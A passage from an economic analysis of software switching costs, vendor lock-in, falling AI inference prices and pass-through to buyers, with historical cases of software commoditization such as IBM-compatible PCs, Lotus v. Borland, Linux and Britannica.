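Bloomberg, the financial data company, had a harder time with the later steps. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns to move thousands of code projects to newer internal tools. One replaced the system that builds programs written in C++, and the other changed how the company packages programs written in Python. A central team used AI to prepare each change and sent it to the engineers who owned the project.

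| Outcome two months or more later | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The AI took an average of 48 seconds per run for a C++ project and about seven minutes for a Python one. The team's experts estimated that the same work would take one to two days by hand, and the cost of running the models was negligible compared with the cost of the engineers' time. But by the end of June 2026, the owners had accepted only 729 of the 2,333 changes. They still had to review, test and install each one, and they never made a decision on most of them.

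The figures understate how useful the AI was. Owners of 34 of the 51 Python projects that rejected a change later made the move themselves, and 14 of them reused most of what the AI had written. The owners also had no deadline and gained little immediately from the work, whereas a company that wants to cut its software bill has a reason to finish it. The models were older ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but a better model would not have helped much where the people receiving the changes caused the delay.

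Engineers accepted changes more than three times as often in Bloomberg's C++ campaign as in its Python campaign, which also gives a rough idea of how much the risk of failure matters. Bloomberg's system could build each C++ project and run its tests before anyone saw the change, so reviewers knew that it worked. A faulty Python change could pass all the automatic checks and fail only when the owner put it into use. Corchero and colleagues caution that the campaigns differed in other ways, such as the C++ projects being more alike and an engineer helping part-time with the reviews. Still, AI probably reduces the risk of switching software most when a company can test the new system thoroughly in advance. A payroll program that can be checked against last year's records is therefore easier to replace than a program that guides people's decisions.

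Google and Bloomberg each controlled both the old system and the new one, so neither was changing supplier or needed permission to read the data. Bloomberg also relied on detailed records of how its Python programs ran in daily use, because it could not tell from the code alone which parts were still active. A company that leaves an online service may not have such records, since the supplier runs the program.

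The public evidence on moves between suppliers is mainly claims by companies that want the business. Amazon's cloud division advertises an AI service that it says can move certain programs off Microsoft's Windows up to four times as fast as older methods. *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* (Sobrado, 2026), an opinion article in the business magazine Entrepreneur, argues that AI now does the tedious work of such moves, so small companies can bargain harder with their suppliers. The argument about bargaining is sound, because a believable threat to leave lowers the limit on what a supplier can charge. But supporting the headline would require measurements of what a complete change of supplier now costs.

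How much AI reduces the need for retraining is harder to judge. An AI assistant can answer questions about an unfamiliar program, or carry out plain-language requests so that the user never has to learn the menus. The Google and Bloomberg projects provide no evidence on this, because they changed code that ordinary staff never see. Shared working habits take longer to change than one person's knowledge of a program, and an assistant does little to speed that up.

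AI could make it easier to find an alternative program, and to test it by running it alongside the old one on the same data. It could also reduce the effort of giving a new provider the information the old one had. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, gives the example of a taxpayer who stays with the same tax preparer to avoid explaining her finances to a new one. An AI assistant that already had her financial details could pass them on. The paper describes this possibility but does not measure its effect.

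The switching costs created by contracts and compliance depend more on other people's consent. AI can find the date by which a customer must give notice and draft the documents an auditor wants, but it cannot cancel the remaining payments or sign the auditor's approval. A customer with a year left on a contract at $30 per user per month still owes $360 per user, as much as the entire cost of moving in the earlier example. The American telephone regulator faced the same problem when toll-free numbers became portable. It let large customers cancel contracts that were still in force, and AT&T renegotiated many of them preemptively.

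A cut from $360 to $90 therefore looks optimistic at present. Suppose half of the $360 goes to moving data and rewriting integrations, and AI halves that part, as Google's developers estimated for their own work. The cost of moving then falls to $270, and the pricing limit falls from $30 to $27.50. For the limit to fall to $22.50, AI would have to remove three quarters of the $360, including much of the cost of retraining and risk.

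AI can also create new switching costs. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that suppliers deepen lock-in when they add AI features to their products. A company that has spent two years adapting an assistant to its vocabulary and procedures would also have to redo that work if it switched suppliers. The paper predicts that companies that write their own software will escape this but depend more on providers of AI and computing power, which it describes as easier to replace.

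### How suppliers make leaving harder

A supplier with 100,000 users, charging the full $30 a month, would lose $9 million a year if the limit fell to $22.50, so it can afford to spend a good deal to prevent that. Klemperer mentions that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit, and that Kodak tried to keep independent repair firms from servicing its photocopiers. Software suppliers often hold the customer's data, which gives them another way to make switching harder.

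In May 2025, Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, changed its rules for outside developers. The new terms forbid them to export data in bulk through Slack's programming interface, which lets other programs read its messages. Slack also limited many commercial apps from outside its own marketplace to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a million messages would take about 46 days. Salesforce said the changes would protect customers' data, which is a real concern when outside AI companies want to copy years of private conversations. The changes also make it harder for a rival to offer a better search tool for the same messages. Apps that a company builds for its own use kept the higher limit, so a customer's own AI agent can retrieve messages faster than a competitor's app that is subject to the new limit.

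Charging for access can have a similar effect. In March 2025 Celonis, a German company whose software analyses how businesses operate, sued the much larger software maker SAP in California. Celonis alleged that SAP was using its control over customers' data to make outside analysis tools prohibitively expensive, while offering a competing tool of its own. If a company has to pay every time another program reads its records, running the old and new systems side by side while it switches will be expensive, even if AI writes the code connecting them for free.

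Longer contracts do not depend on technology. In September 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into how SAP sells maintenance for software that customers run on their own computers. Among other things, the Commission was concerned that SAP systematically extended the initial period during which customers could not end their maintenance contracts, and that it charged customers who left and later came back fees for the time they were away. Opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law, and SAP said its policies followed the rules.

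Restrictions like these also have a downside for the supplier, because new customers who notice them may demand a lower opening price, as in Klemperer's model, or choose a rival that promises to make leaving easy. The restrictions work best on customers who have already committed to a supplier, who also have the most to gain from lower switching costs.

### The EU's rules on leaving a cloud provider

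The European Union has dealt with some of these obstacles by law. Its Data Act, most of which has applied since September 12, 2025, sets switching rules for providers of rented computing power and of software used over the internet. The rules don't cover programs that run only on a customer's own machines.

A provider must let customers leave with no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but has to explain why. Customers can take the data they put in and the data their use of the service produced, and they have at least another 30 days afterwards to retrieve it. The provider may withhold its own trade secrets.

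The Act also phases out switching charges, including fees for transferring data out. Until January 12, 2027, providers can charge no more than the switch costs them, and from that date they can't charge at all. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped their transfer fees for customers leaving their clouds in early 2024, under some conditions. Providers can still charge transfer fees to customers who use two providers at the same time, but only at cost.

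The Act does not count ordinary subscription fees or early-termination penalties as switching charges. A supplier could therefore offer a discount for a three-year commitment and penalize customers who leave early, which would preserve some of the lock-in that the Act removes elsewhere. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, mainly those for custom-made services, but kept the limits on switching charges.

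The Data Act entitles customers to their data but leaves them to convert it and rebuild their integrations, which is the work AI does best. Neither the Act nor AI does much to reduce retraining. The Act also allows about three months for a switch (two months' notice and a 30-day move), whereas Lyons found that number portability affected mobile prices only where the transfer took five days or less. The comparison is loose, because business customers plan further ahead than people changing phone company, but a supplier with three months' warning has plenty of time to make a counteroffer to the customer who is leaving and keep the price unchanged for the rest.

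## The falling price of AI models and how much of it reaches software buyers

Even when customers can easily switch suppliers, the price they pay has to cover the cost of serving them. For software with AI features, that cost now includes inference, the computing needed to run a model to answer a request. The price of such software therefore depends partly on what AI models cost and partly on pass-through, the share of a change in marginal cost that shows up in the price.

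### How much of a saving sellers pass on

Suppose the number of customers falls in a straight line as the price p rises, and reaches zero at a price of A. A monopolist with marginal cost c then earns a profit proportional to

(p − c) × (A − p)

This product is zero at p = c and p = A and largest halfway between them, so the monopolist charges (A + c)/2. If c falls by a dollar, the price falls by 50 cents.

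Competition raises that share. In a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, n identical sellers each choose how many customers to serve, and the price settles at the level where all of them find enough buyers. Let s be the drop in price that attracts one more customer. A seller with q customers gains a markup of p − c on the extra customer but loses s on each of the others, so it stops expanding when p − c = s × q. The sellers have n × q customers between them, which means that A − p = s × n × q. Putting the two together gives

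p = (A + n × c) / (n + 1)

so the sellers pass on n/(n + 1) of any change in c. The table takes A as $50 a month and lets inference, the only marginal cost, fall from $10 to $2 per user.

| Sellers | Price before | Price after | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $26.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $23.33 | $18.00 | $5.33 |
| 5 | $16.67 | $10.00 | $6.67 |
| 20 | $11.90 | $4.29 | $7.62 |

The monopolist keeps half of the $8 saving as a higher markup, which rises from $20 to $24.

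These fractions assume a straight-line demand curve. If a 1 percent price rise always reduced a monopolist's sales by 2 percent, it would charge twice its marginal cost, and its price would fall by $16, from $20 to $4. In the Salop model, the markup doesn't depend on marginal cost, so sellers pass on the whole $8 cost saving. Nobody has measured which demand curve fits AI software, but in the straight-line case more competition clearly means more pass-through.

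How much the price falls also depends on how many sellers get the saving. If only one of the five sellers cut its inference cost by $8, the price would fall by $1.33. Customers therefore gain much more from a cheaper model that every software company can rent than from a cost-saving technique that one company keeps to itself.

Most software companies rent their models from an AI company, which adds its own markup. If a monopolist AI company sells to a monopolist software company, each passes on half of its cost savings, so $2 of an $8 fall in the AI company's costs reaches the user. With five competing firms at each level, $5.56 reaches the user. Tougher price competition between software companies can also lead the AI company to raise its price. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), this happens under some cost conditions, because the competition brings in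 more users and so raises demand for inference.

### A thousandfold fall in price, and a flat average

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this market using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection, and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Azure data show how much each business customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. A 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data.

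To compare models of equal ability, the researchers grouped them by their scores on an index of eight tests, covering skills such as mathematics and programming, and tracked the cheapest model at each level. The lowest price for a model as able as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. By comparison, deregulation cut the price of American long-distance calls by about 90 percent in 15 years. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, reproduces passages from the journal article that give three causes for the fall in AI prices. Better designs and training let smaller models reach the same ability, better hardware and software make a given model cheaper to run, and competition reduces the markup.

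Other estimates differ because they hold something else fixed. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that show prices falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The price of matching GPT-4 on advanced science questions falls about fortyfold a year, or 1,600-fold over two years, which is close to the thousandfold estimate. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026 and estimates that prices in the cheapest tier of models halve every 1.1 years. That decline is much slower, but the models in each tier also improve over time.

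Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. Any company with enough chips can host one. The number of companies selling inference on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and each of the 14 most widely hosted open-weight models had at least ten sellers there.

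Yet most customers paid for closed models. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30 percent, but its detailed data show the share rising from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then falling to 25 percent by December. A tenfold price difference that persists among models with similar scores suggests customers do not regard them as interchangeable. Buyers may care about abilities the tests do not measure, or about privacy, support and reputation.

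The average price that OpenRouter customers paid barely changed during 2025, because they used the falling prices to upgrade to better models. The price of input, the text that a customer sends to the model, stayed near $1 per million tokens, while the price of output, the text that the model writes, moved between about $2 and $4. The model used for the median token scored 0.30 on the ability index at the start of the year and 0.44 at the end. A company that pays $3 for a good model may find a year later that the same ability costs 10 cents, and then spend $3 on a better one.

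Some uses don't need the newest models. Programmers chose the most capable models on average, while people translating text used much weaker ones and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens. Sellers of translation software can therefore pass on a large saving if competition makes them. Sellers of coding tools may keep paying for the newest models to avoid losing customers to a rival with a better one, in which case their customers get a better product at a similar price.

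### How buyers respond to cheaper tokens

Whether companies spend more or less on AI as it gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, a lower price increases total spending. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from day-to-day changes in the relative prices of companies that host the same open-weight model, which keeps model quality constant. At their preferred estimate of 1.11, a host that halved its price would sell about 2.16 times as many tokens and take in about 8 percent more revenue.

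Part of that increase comes from rival hosts, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. If it were 0.5, halving every price would increase use by 41 percent and cut total spending by 29 percent. The researchers therefore doubt that price cuts increase total spending in the short run, but they leave open whether cuts could do so over several years, as companies find new uses and build products around them. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that business spending on this kind of access grew from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. Better models also contributed to that growth.

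An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies that sell access to the same model. If buyers saw the hosts as interchangeable, a small price cut should bring a host nearly all the traffic. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate may also partly reflect the effect of demand on prices. But many buyers evidently don't switch to the cheapest host, even on a marketplace that makes switching easy.

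The Azure data support the same conclusion. The share of business customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those customers still relied on one model for over 90 percent of their use. The researchers interpret this as experimentation. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models, but those apps came largely from start-ups, and OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. Azure offered few closed models apart from OpenAI's at the time, so its figures exclude customers' use of rival models through other services.

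When companies do change models, they often stay with the same supplier. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, users switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, with little effect on the use of OpenAI's or Google's models. Individual models still lost their lead quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none had existed in February. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the whole market, so these shares describe its customers better than business in general.

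### Why the bill can rise while prices fall

AI bills can rise even as prices fall, because AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, gives an example in which the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but a job that used to take one unit now takes 50, so the bill rises from $1 to $5. He also reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, after 5,000 engineers took up a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. At those rates, the agent cost $2.5 million to $10 million a month.

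Watkins attributes much of the increase to the number of tokens agents use, citing the April 2026 study *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by Bai, Huang and colleagues. Agents in the study used about a thousand times as many tokens as "an equivalent chat request" and up to 30 times as many on one run of a task as on another. The researchers had eight models attempt each of 500 real programming problems four times and counted the tokens.

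Both figures come from the paper's abstract, and the body qualifies them. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a short reasoning exercise, but these were different tasks from separate collections, so the comparison does not show that an agent uses a thousand times as many tokens as a chatbot for the same job. The thirtyfold difference between runs is an extreme case. On average, the most expensive of the four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

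Most of the tokens come from rereading. An agent works in rounds, and in each one the model receives the full history of the job, including every file it has opened. Suppliers charge less for text that the model has processed recently, which they call cached input. OpenAI calculates its token charge as

new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate

The prices that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model, are $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. Suppose each round adds 1,800 tokens of new input and 200 tokens of output to the history. After k rounds the model has reread 2,000 × k × (k − 1)/2 tokens, a number that grows roughly with the square of k. Leaving out the small fee for storing text in the cache, the costs are:

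| Rounds | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0036 | $0 | $0.002 | $0.0056 |
| 50 | $0.18 | $0.49 | $0.10 | $0.77 |
| 100 | $0.36 | $1.98 | $0.20 | $2.54 |

The job with 50 rounds uses 1,275 times as many tokens as a single question but costs about 140 times as much, because most of the tokens are cached and therefore cheaper. Doubling the number of rounds more than triples the cost.

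Spending more on an attempt did not reliably improve the result. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off, and that in the expensive attempts the models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Token use also differed greatly between models. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, so a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) confirmed in separate experiments that input makes up most of the tokens used and that token use varies between runs.

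Cutting tokens can even raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38 percent of the text an agent's tools returned. The bill rose by 6.8 percent because the agent needed extra rounds to work out what was missing and read it again.

In the earlier example, inference cost fell from $10 to $2 per user because the price of tokens fell by 80 percent while usage stayed the same. If the seller adds an agent and each user uses five times as many tokens, the cost returns to $10 and there is no saving to pass on. If each uses ten times as many, the cost is $20, and a monopolist would raise its price by $5 even if customers valued the product no more than before. Customers who find the agent useful would probably pay even more. They may still be better off, since they are buying more work than they used to.

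### Price cuts in 2026

In 2025, suppliers of closed models rarely changed a model's price after launch, and new versions often cost the same as the old ones. That changed in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut two prices three weeks after introducing the models, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

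| Model line | Before the cuts | After the first cut | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (cheapest) | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.10 / 0.50 (GPT-6) |
| OpenAI Terra | 2.50 / 15 | 2 / 12 | 1 / 5 (GPT-6.1) |
| OpenAI Sol | 5 / 30 | 4 / 20 | 2 / 10 (GPT-6) |
| Anthropic Fable | 10 / 50 | none | 8 / 40 (Fable 5.2) |

OpenAI first cut the prices of Luna and Terra on July 30, then Sol's in August, initially as a promotion. The next versions of Luna and Sol came out on September 22, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). Luna's input price fell by 90 percent in less than two months. Anthropic reports its own price cut of 20 percent in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

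In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to efficiency. It said its own AI had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs its models, which helped reduce the cost of serving them by 20 percent. Luna's price fell by 80 percent, so OpenAI must also have had other savings, accepted a lower markup, or both. The company says Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6 percent of the cost per task, a sixteenfold fall in a year. Because this comparison is per task, it already accounts for differences in how many tokens the models use.

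Prices rose for the most advanced models. GPT-6 Astra, which replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's most advanced general model, costs $10 and $50, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. Anthropic had also raised its top price with Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder reported cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 5.7 percent higher on the same kind of ability index. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which The Decoder described as approaching Fable 5's performance at half the price, so buyers who can wait a few months for the newest abilities pay much less for them.

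Some cuts don't show up in the headline prices. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as GPT-6 Sol for new input and output, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) lists its cached input at $0.10, half the earlier rate. For agents, which reread earlier input, this price matters more than the advertised ones. The cut alone would lower the cost of the 50-round job from $0.77 to about $0.53.

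Savings can reach software users without a fall in subscription prices. When OpenAI made its Luna and Terra models cheaper in July, it left the prices of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex unchanged but counted use of the two models less heavily against subscribers' limits. This helped subscribers who often reached their limits but not those who seldom used the products.

### The commodity trap

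If AI models become interchangeable, most of the savings from their falling cost should go to the companies that build on them. In their August 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the writer Akash Kapur call this the "commodity trap" and expect AI companies to escape it by selling something harder to replace.

The price war described earlier is known as the Bertrand paradox. If products are identical and buyers can switch freely, even two sellers will undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that inference comes unusually close to these conditions. Several companies offer models of similar ability and spend similar amounts to build them, they can sell anywhere and change prices at will, and software that works with every supplier makes switching easy. Competition from slightly weaker models also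 makes it hard for the leaders to collude to keep prices high.

If sellers of AI models charge only marginal cost, they have nothing left to pay for training and data centres. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that, with a 5 percent net margin, recovering an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion in five years would require yearly revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. This probably overstates the revenue needed, because net margin already deducts the yearly write-down of equipment, so the calculation counts part of the investment twice. But their main point doesn't depend on the calculation. If sellers can't recover their fixed costs, some will leave the market, and prices may rise again once only a few remain.

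The market data only partly support the argument. Closed models kept most of their customers even though open-weight rivals cost a tenth as much, and new Claude models drew users mainly from older Claude models. Those facts fit a market of distinct products better than a commodity market. But the data end in 2025, and the price cuts of 2026 look like what Narayanan and Kapur predict. Their prediction is also about a later stage, when new training runs no longer improve models as quickly and rivals have had time to catch up.

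### Lock-in to an AI company's work system

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to escape falling model prices by moving from selling tokens to selling products, and then agents that work inside a customer's organisation. In their view, Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, is the first product from a major AI company that works more like a digital employee than a tool. Such a system collects a company's documents, the history of its decisions, and instructions for how each team likes its work done. The underlying model might be easy to replace, but a rival's agent would start without that knowledge.

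In the earlier example, a switching cost of $360 per user, spread over three years, let a supplier charge $10 a month more than its rivals. If an AI system were equally costly to leave, its seller could keep the entire $8 saving from cheaper inference.

Habit could also discourage buyers from switching suppliers. Staff who learn to direct one company's agents may find another's awkward, and they may also forget how to do the work themselves. Some users become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after such users complained. For work that is hard to judge even after it is done, such as strategic advice, a buyer may rely on a supplier's reputation and ignore a cheaper offer.

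Narayanan and Kapur give several good reasons to doubt that the lock-in will be as strong as the essay suggests. Much of the valuable data is in systems that companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP control, so AI companies can't easily reach it. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that customers already pay for. Open standards might make the layer that coordinates agents easy to replace, and large customers can insist on portability before they sign. OpenAI's GPT store, an attempt to build a marketplace around its chatbot, did not succeed.

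How easily a customer can switch AI suppliers also depends on how the system stores its knowledge. Notes, instructions and past conversations are text, so if the customer can export them, a rival's AI can read them as easily as the original one. A customer usually can't take a fine-tuned model, one that the supplier has trained further on the customer's examples, to a rival. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and will keep customers' existing fine-tuned models only until it retires the versions they are based on. That removes one source of lock-in at OpenAI and leaves knowledge stored as text, which AI is best at transferring.

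Customers have the most bargaining power before an agent has learned much about them. Watkins advises companies to limit contracts for widely available AI abilities to 12 months and to require the right to export their prompts, workflows and test data. Large companies can negotiate such terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard contract.

An AI company that sells finished products competes with the software companies that rent its models. Narayanan and Kapur mention AI researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that the leading AI companies will let their rental business decline to protect more profitable products. Independent software companies would then depend on open-weight models, which have so far trailed the best closed models by some months.

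## Earlier products that became commodities, and who gained

Cheaper programming, easier switching and cheaper AI models all push software toward becoming a commodity. Personal computers, server software and encyclopaedias have already become cheap or free, but Microsoft kept charging for Office despite decades of free competition. The company that started the price cuts was often not the one that profited from them.

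### IBM-compatible personal computers

IBM's personal computer, introduced in August 1981, used parts that anyone could buy, and IBM published a manual describing how they connected. The software developer Joel Spolsky argues in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that IBM wanted other companies to make cheap memory cards, disk drives and printers, which would make its computers more attractive. Companies did make these, but others used the same manual to build whole computers. IBM owned the BIOS, a small built-in program that starts the machine, so Compaq and others wrote their own versions without copying IBM's code. Microsoft supplied the operating system under a contract that let it sell the same system to IBM's rivals. Programs written for an IBM computer therefore also ran on a Compaq, and buyers could choose between the two computers on price.

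Tracking that price is difficult, because each year's computers were much better than the last. A quality-adjusted price corrects for the improvement. Economists often estimate it with a hedonic regression, which uses the differences between models on sale to work out what buyers pay for each feature:

ln(price) = a + b × speed + c × memory + … + d(year)

The last term is the part of the price that depends only on the year. If it falls by 0.36 from one year to the next, a computer with the same features has become 30 percent cheaper.

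In *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1993) found that the price of a computer of the same quality fell by an average of about 30 percent a year from 1989 to 1992. They report that the average price of the models on sale fell by only about 11 percent a year. At those rates, someone who paid $3,000 for an average computer could three years later buy one just as good for about $1,030, or the new average computer for about $2,100.

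Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport's *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (2000) covers a longer period, 1976 to 1999. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) reports that study's estimate as a 27 percent fall in price per year, but expresses doubt that the simple machines sold before the IBM PC are comparable with later ones.

Cloning explains only part of the fall in computer prices. *In an era of rising prices, computers have gotten cheaper*, a public radio report from WBHM, attributes the fall to shrinking transistors, which would have lowered costs no matter who made the machines. Competition between clone makers forced them to pass those savings on to buyers.

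By 2002, according to Spolsky, computer makers' margins were so thin that they found it extremely hard to make a profit, while Microsoft earned more with every PC sold. Intel, which made most of the processors, benefited in the same way.

In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson reject the common conclusion that IBM gave away its future by leaving these two parts to outsiders. IBM's PC business did so well at first that on its own it would have been the third largest computer company in the world. The trouble began when IBM sold PCs to the large companies that also bought its mainframes. Those customers took faults in the PCs as a sign of problems across IBM. IBM then gave control of PCs to the mainframe business, whose managers wanted them built on IBM's private standards to support mainframe sales. Customers and partners could no longer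 trust IBM to keep its designs open. If this account is right, the open design made PCs a commodity, but IBM's internal conflicts explain much of why it did so badly in that market.

### Spreadsheets and office suites

Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, had 469 commands in more than 50 menus. Its users learned the commands and combined them into macros, which run a series of commands with a single keystroke. Moving to another spreadsheet meant learning new menus and rewriting the macros. In 1987 a rival, Borland, released Quattro, a spreadsheet that included a nearly identical copy of the Lotus menus. Borland had written its own code, but Lotus sued over the menus.

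A trial court ruled for Lotus. Borland then removed the menus but kept a feature that could run some Lotus macros, and the court ruled against that too. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in *Lotus v. Borland* (1995). Judge Stahl's opinion compared the menu commands to the buttons on a video recorder. Users need the commands to operate the program, so they are a "method of operation", which American copyright law does not protect. This exemption did not cover Lotus's code, because a rival could offer the same functions with different code.

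In a separate opinion, Judge Boudin wrote that if Lotus owned the menus, its users would be captives because of the time they, not Lotus, had put into learning the menus. The ruling let spreadsheet users switch programs and keep the commands they knew, much as number portability later let telephone customers switch carriers and keep their numbers. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1996, according to a later ruling that Occidental College quotes. The split left Borland's victory in place but set no national precedent.

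Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, studied spreadsheets sold from 1987 to 1992 and estimated that programs with the Lotus menu structure cost 46 percent more than otherwise similar programs. A program with 1 percent more existing users cost 0.75 percent more. If the same relationship holds for larger differences, a program with twice as many users could sell for 68 percent more with the same features. The exact figures vary with the sample and the method, according to the paper.

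Spreadsheet prices rose slightly between 1987 and 1992, but the quality-adjusted price fell by 16 percent a year. A spreadsheet of the same quality as one that cost $100 in 1987 therefore cost about $42 in 1992. *Hedonic Price Indexes for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites*, by White, Abel and colleagues, covers 1984 to 2000 using retail prices from PC World magazine. Quality-adjusted prices generally fell by 13 to 16 percent a year for office suites and by 15 to 18 percent for operating systems.

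Operating systems fell in price at least as fast as office suites, although Microsoft faced little competition in operating systems for much of the period. A falling quality-adjusted price therefore isn't proof that a product has become a commodity, because a dominant seller can also lower that price by improving its product without charging more.

Microsoft, which was not a party to the lawsuit, ended up with most of the profit from office software. An earlier version of the spreadsheet study, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1993), suggests one reason. Lotus products carried a premium of $272 on DOS, Microsoft's operating system before Windows, but only $65 on other systems. Customers who moved to Windows had to learn new programs anyway, so their knowledge of the old Lotus menus was worth less. By the time Borland won the right to copy those menus, many users were moving to Microsoft's Excel.

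Microsoft's rivals then faced the same problem as Lotus's rivals had. Even the free StarOffice did not make office software a commodity, because switching from Microsoft Office still took effort. A small difference was enough to keep Spolsky from switching browsers. Mozilla had every feature he wanted but lacked a keyboard shortcut he was used to. By contrast, he could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked at once.

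### Free server software

The operating system Linux, the database MySQL and Apache, a program that delivers web pages, are all free. Their licences let anyone copy and change the code, so no company could charge much for permission to use it. The business scholar Clayton Christensen observed in a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), that Linux was taking hold mainly in web servers. These were a new use for computers, so many customers had no old system to replace and did not face the switching costs that protected Office.

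The licence was free from the start, but customers saved less than the fee they avoided. Suppose a company pays $800 a year for a server's operating system and $1,200 for staff to maintain it. If the free system needs $1,500 of staff time, the company saves $500 a year. A Linux developer once argued that volunteers could rewrite hundreds of device drivers, the programs that control hardware, at no cost. Spolsky made a similar objection, that the volunteers' time was limited and they could have spent it on something else.

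The profits went to companies that sold something to use with the free code. Red Hat sold tested versions of Linux with support, and IBM bought the company for about $34 billion in 2019. Google ran its search engine on Linux without paying a licence fee for every server. Cloud companies later rented out computers with free software already installed. In *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era*, Rickard describes this as hardware turning software into a commodity, the reverse of what happened with PCs.

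### Encyclopaedias

Encyclopædia Britannica had record annual sales of $650 million around 1990, when its printed sets cost $1,500 to $2,000, according to *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. (A)* (Govindarajan and Kopallé, 2002). Microsoft licensed the text of Funk & Wagnalls, a cheaper encyclopaedia sold in supermarkets, and released it on CD-ROM as Encarta in 1993. Many computer makers gave Encarta away with their machines. Encarta was a weaker reference work than Britannica, but it could also help children with school, which was why many parents had bought Britannica.

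Most of the prices below come from Backus and Cabral (2001), in *Britannica and Encarta*. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported the free website.

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Britannica in print, early 1990s | $1,600 |
| Encarta on CD-ROM, at launch | $49.95 |
| Britannica online for homes, 1995 | $120 a year |
| Britannica on CD-ROM, 1996 | $200 |
| Britannica's website, 1999 | free, with advertising |
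| Britannica on CD-ROM, 2001 | $59.95 |

The printed set still cost $1,295 in 2001, but by then anyone could get the text for 96 percent less than the books used to cost.

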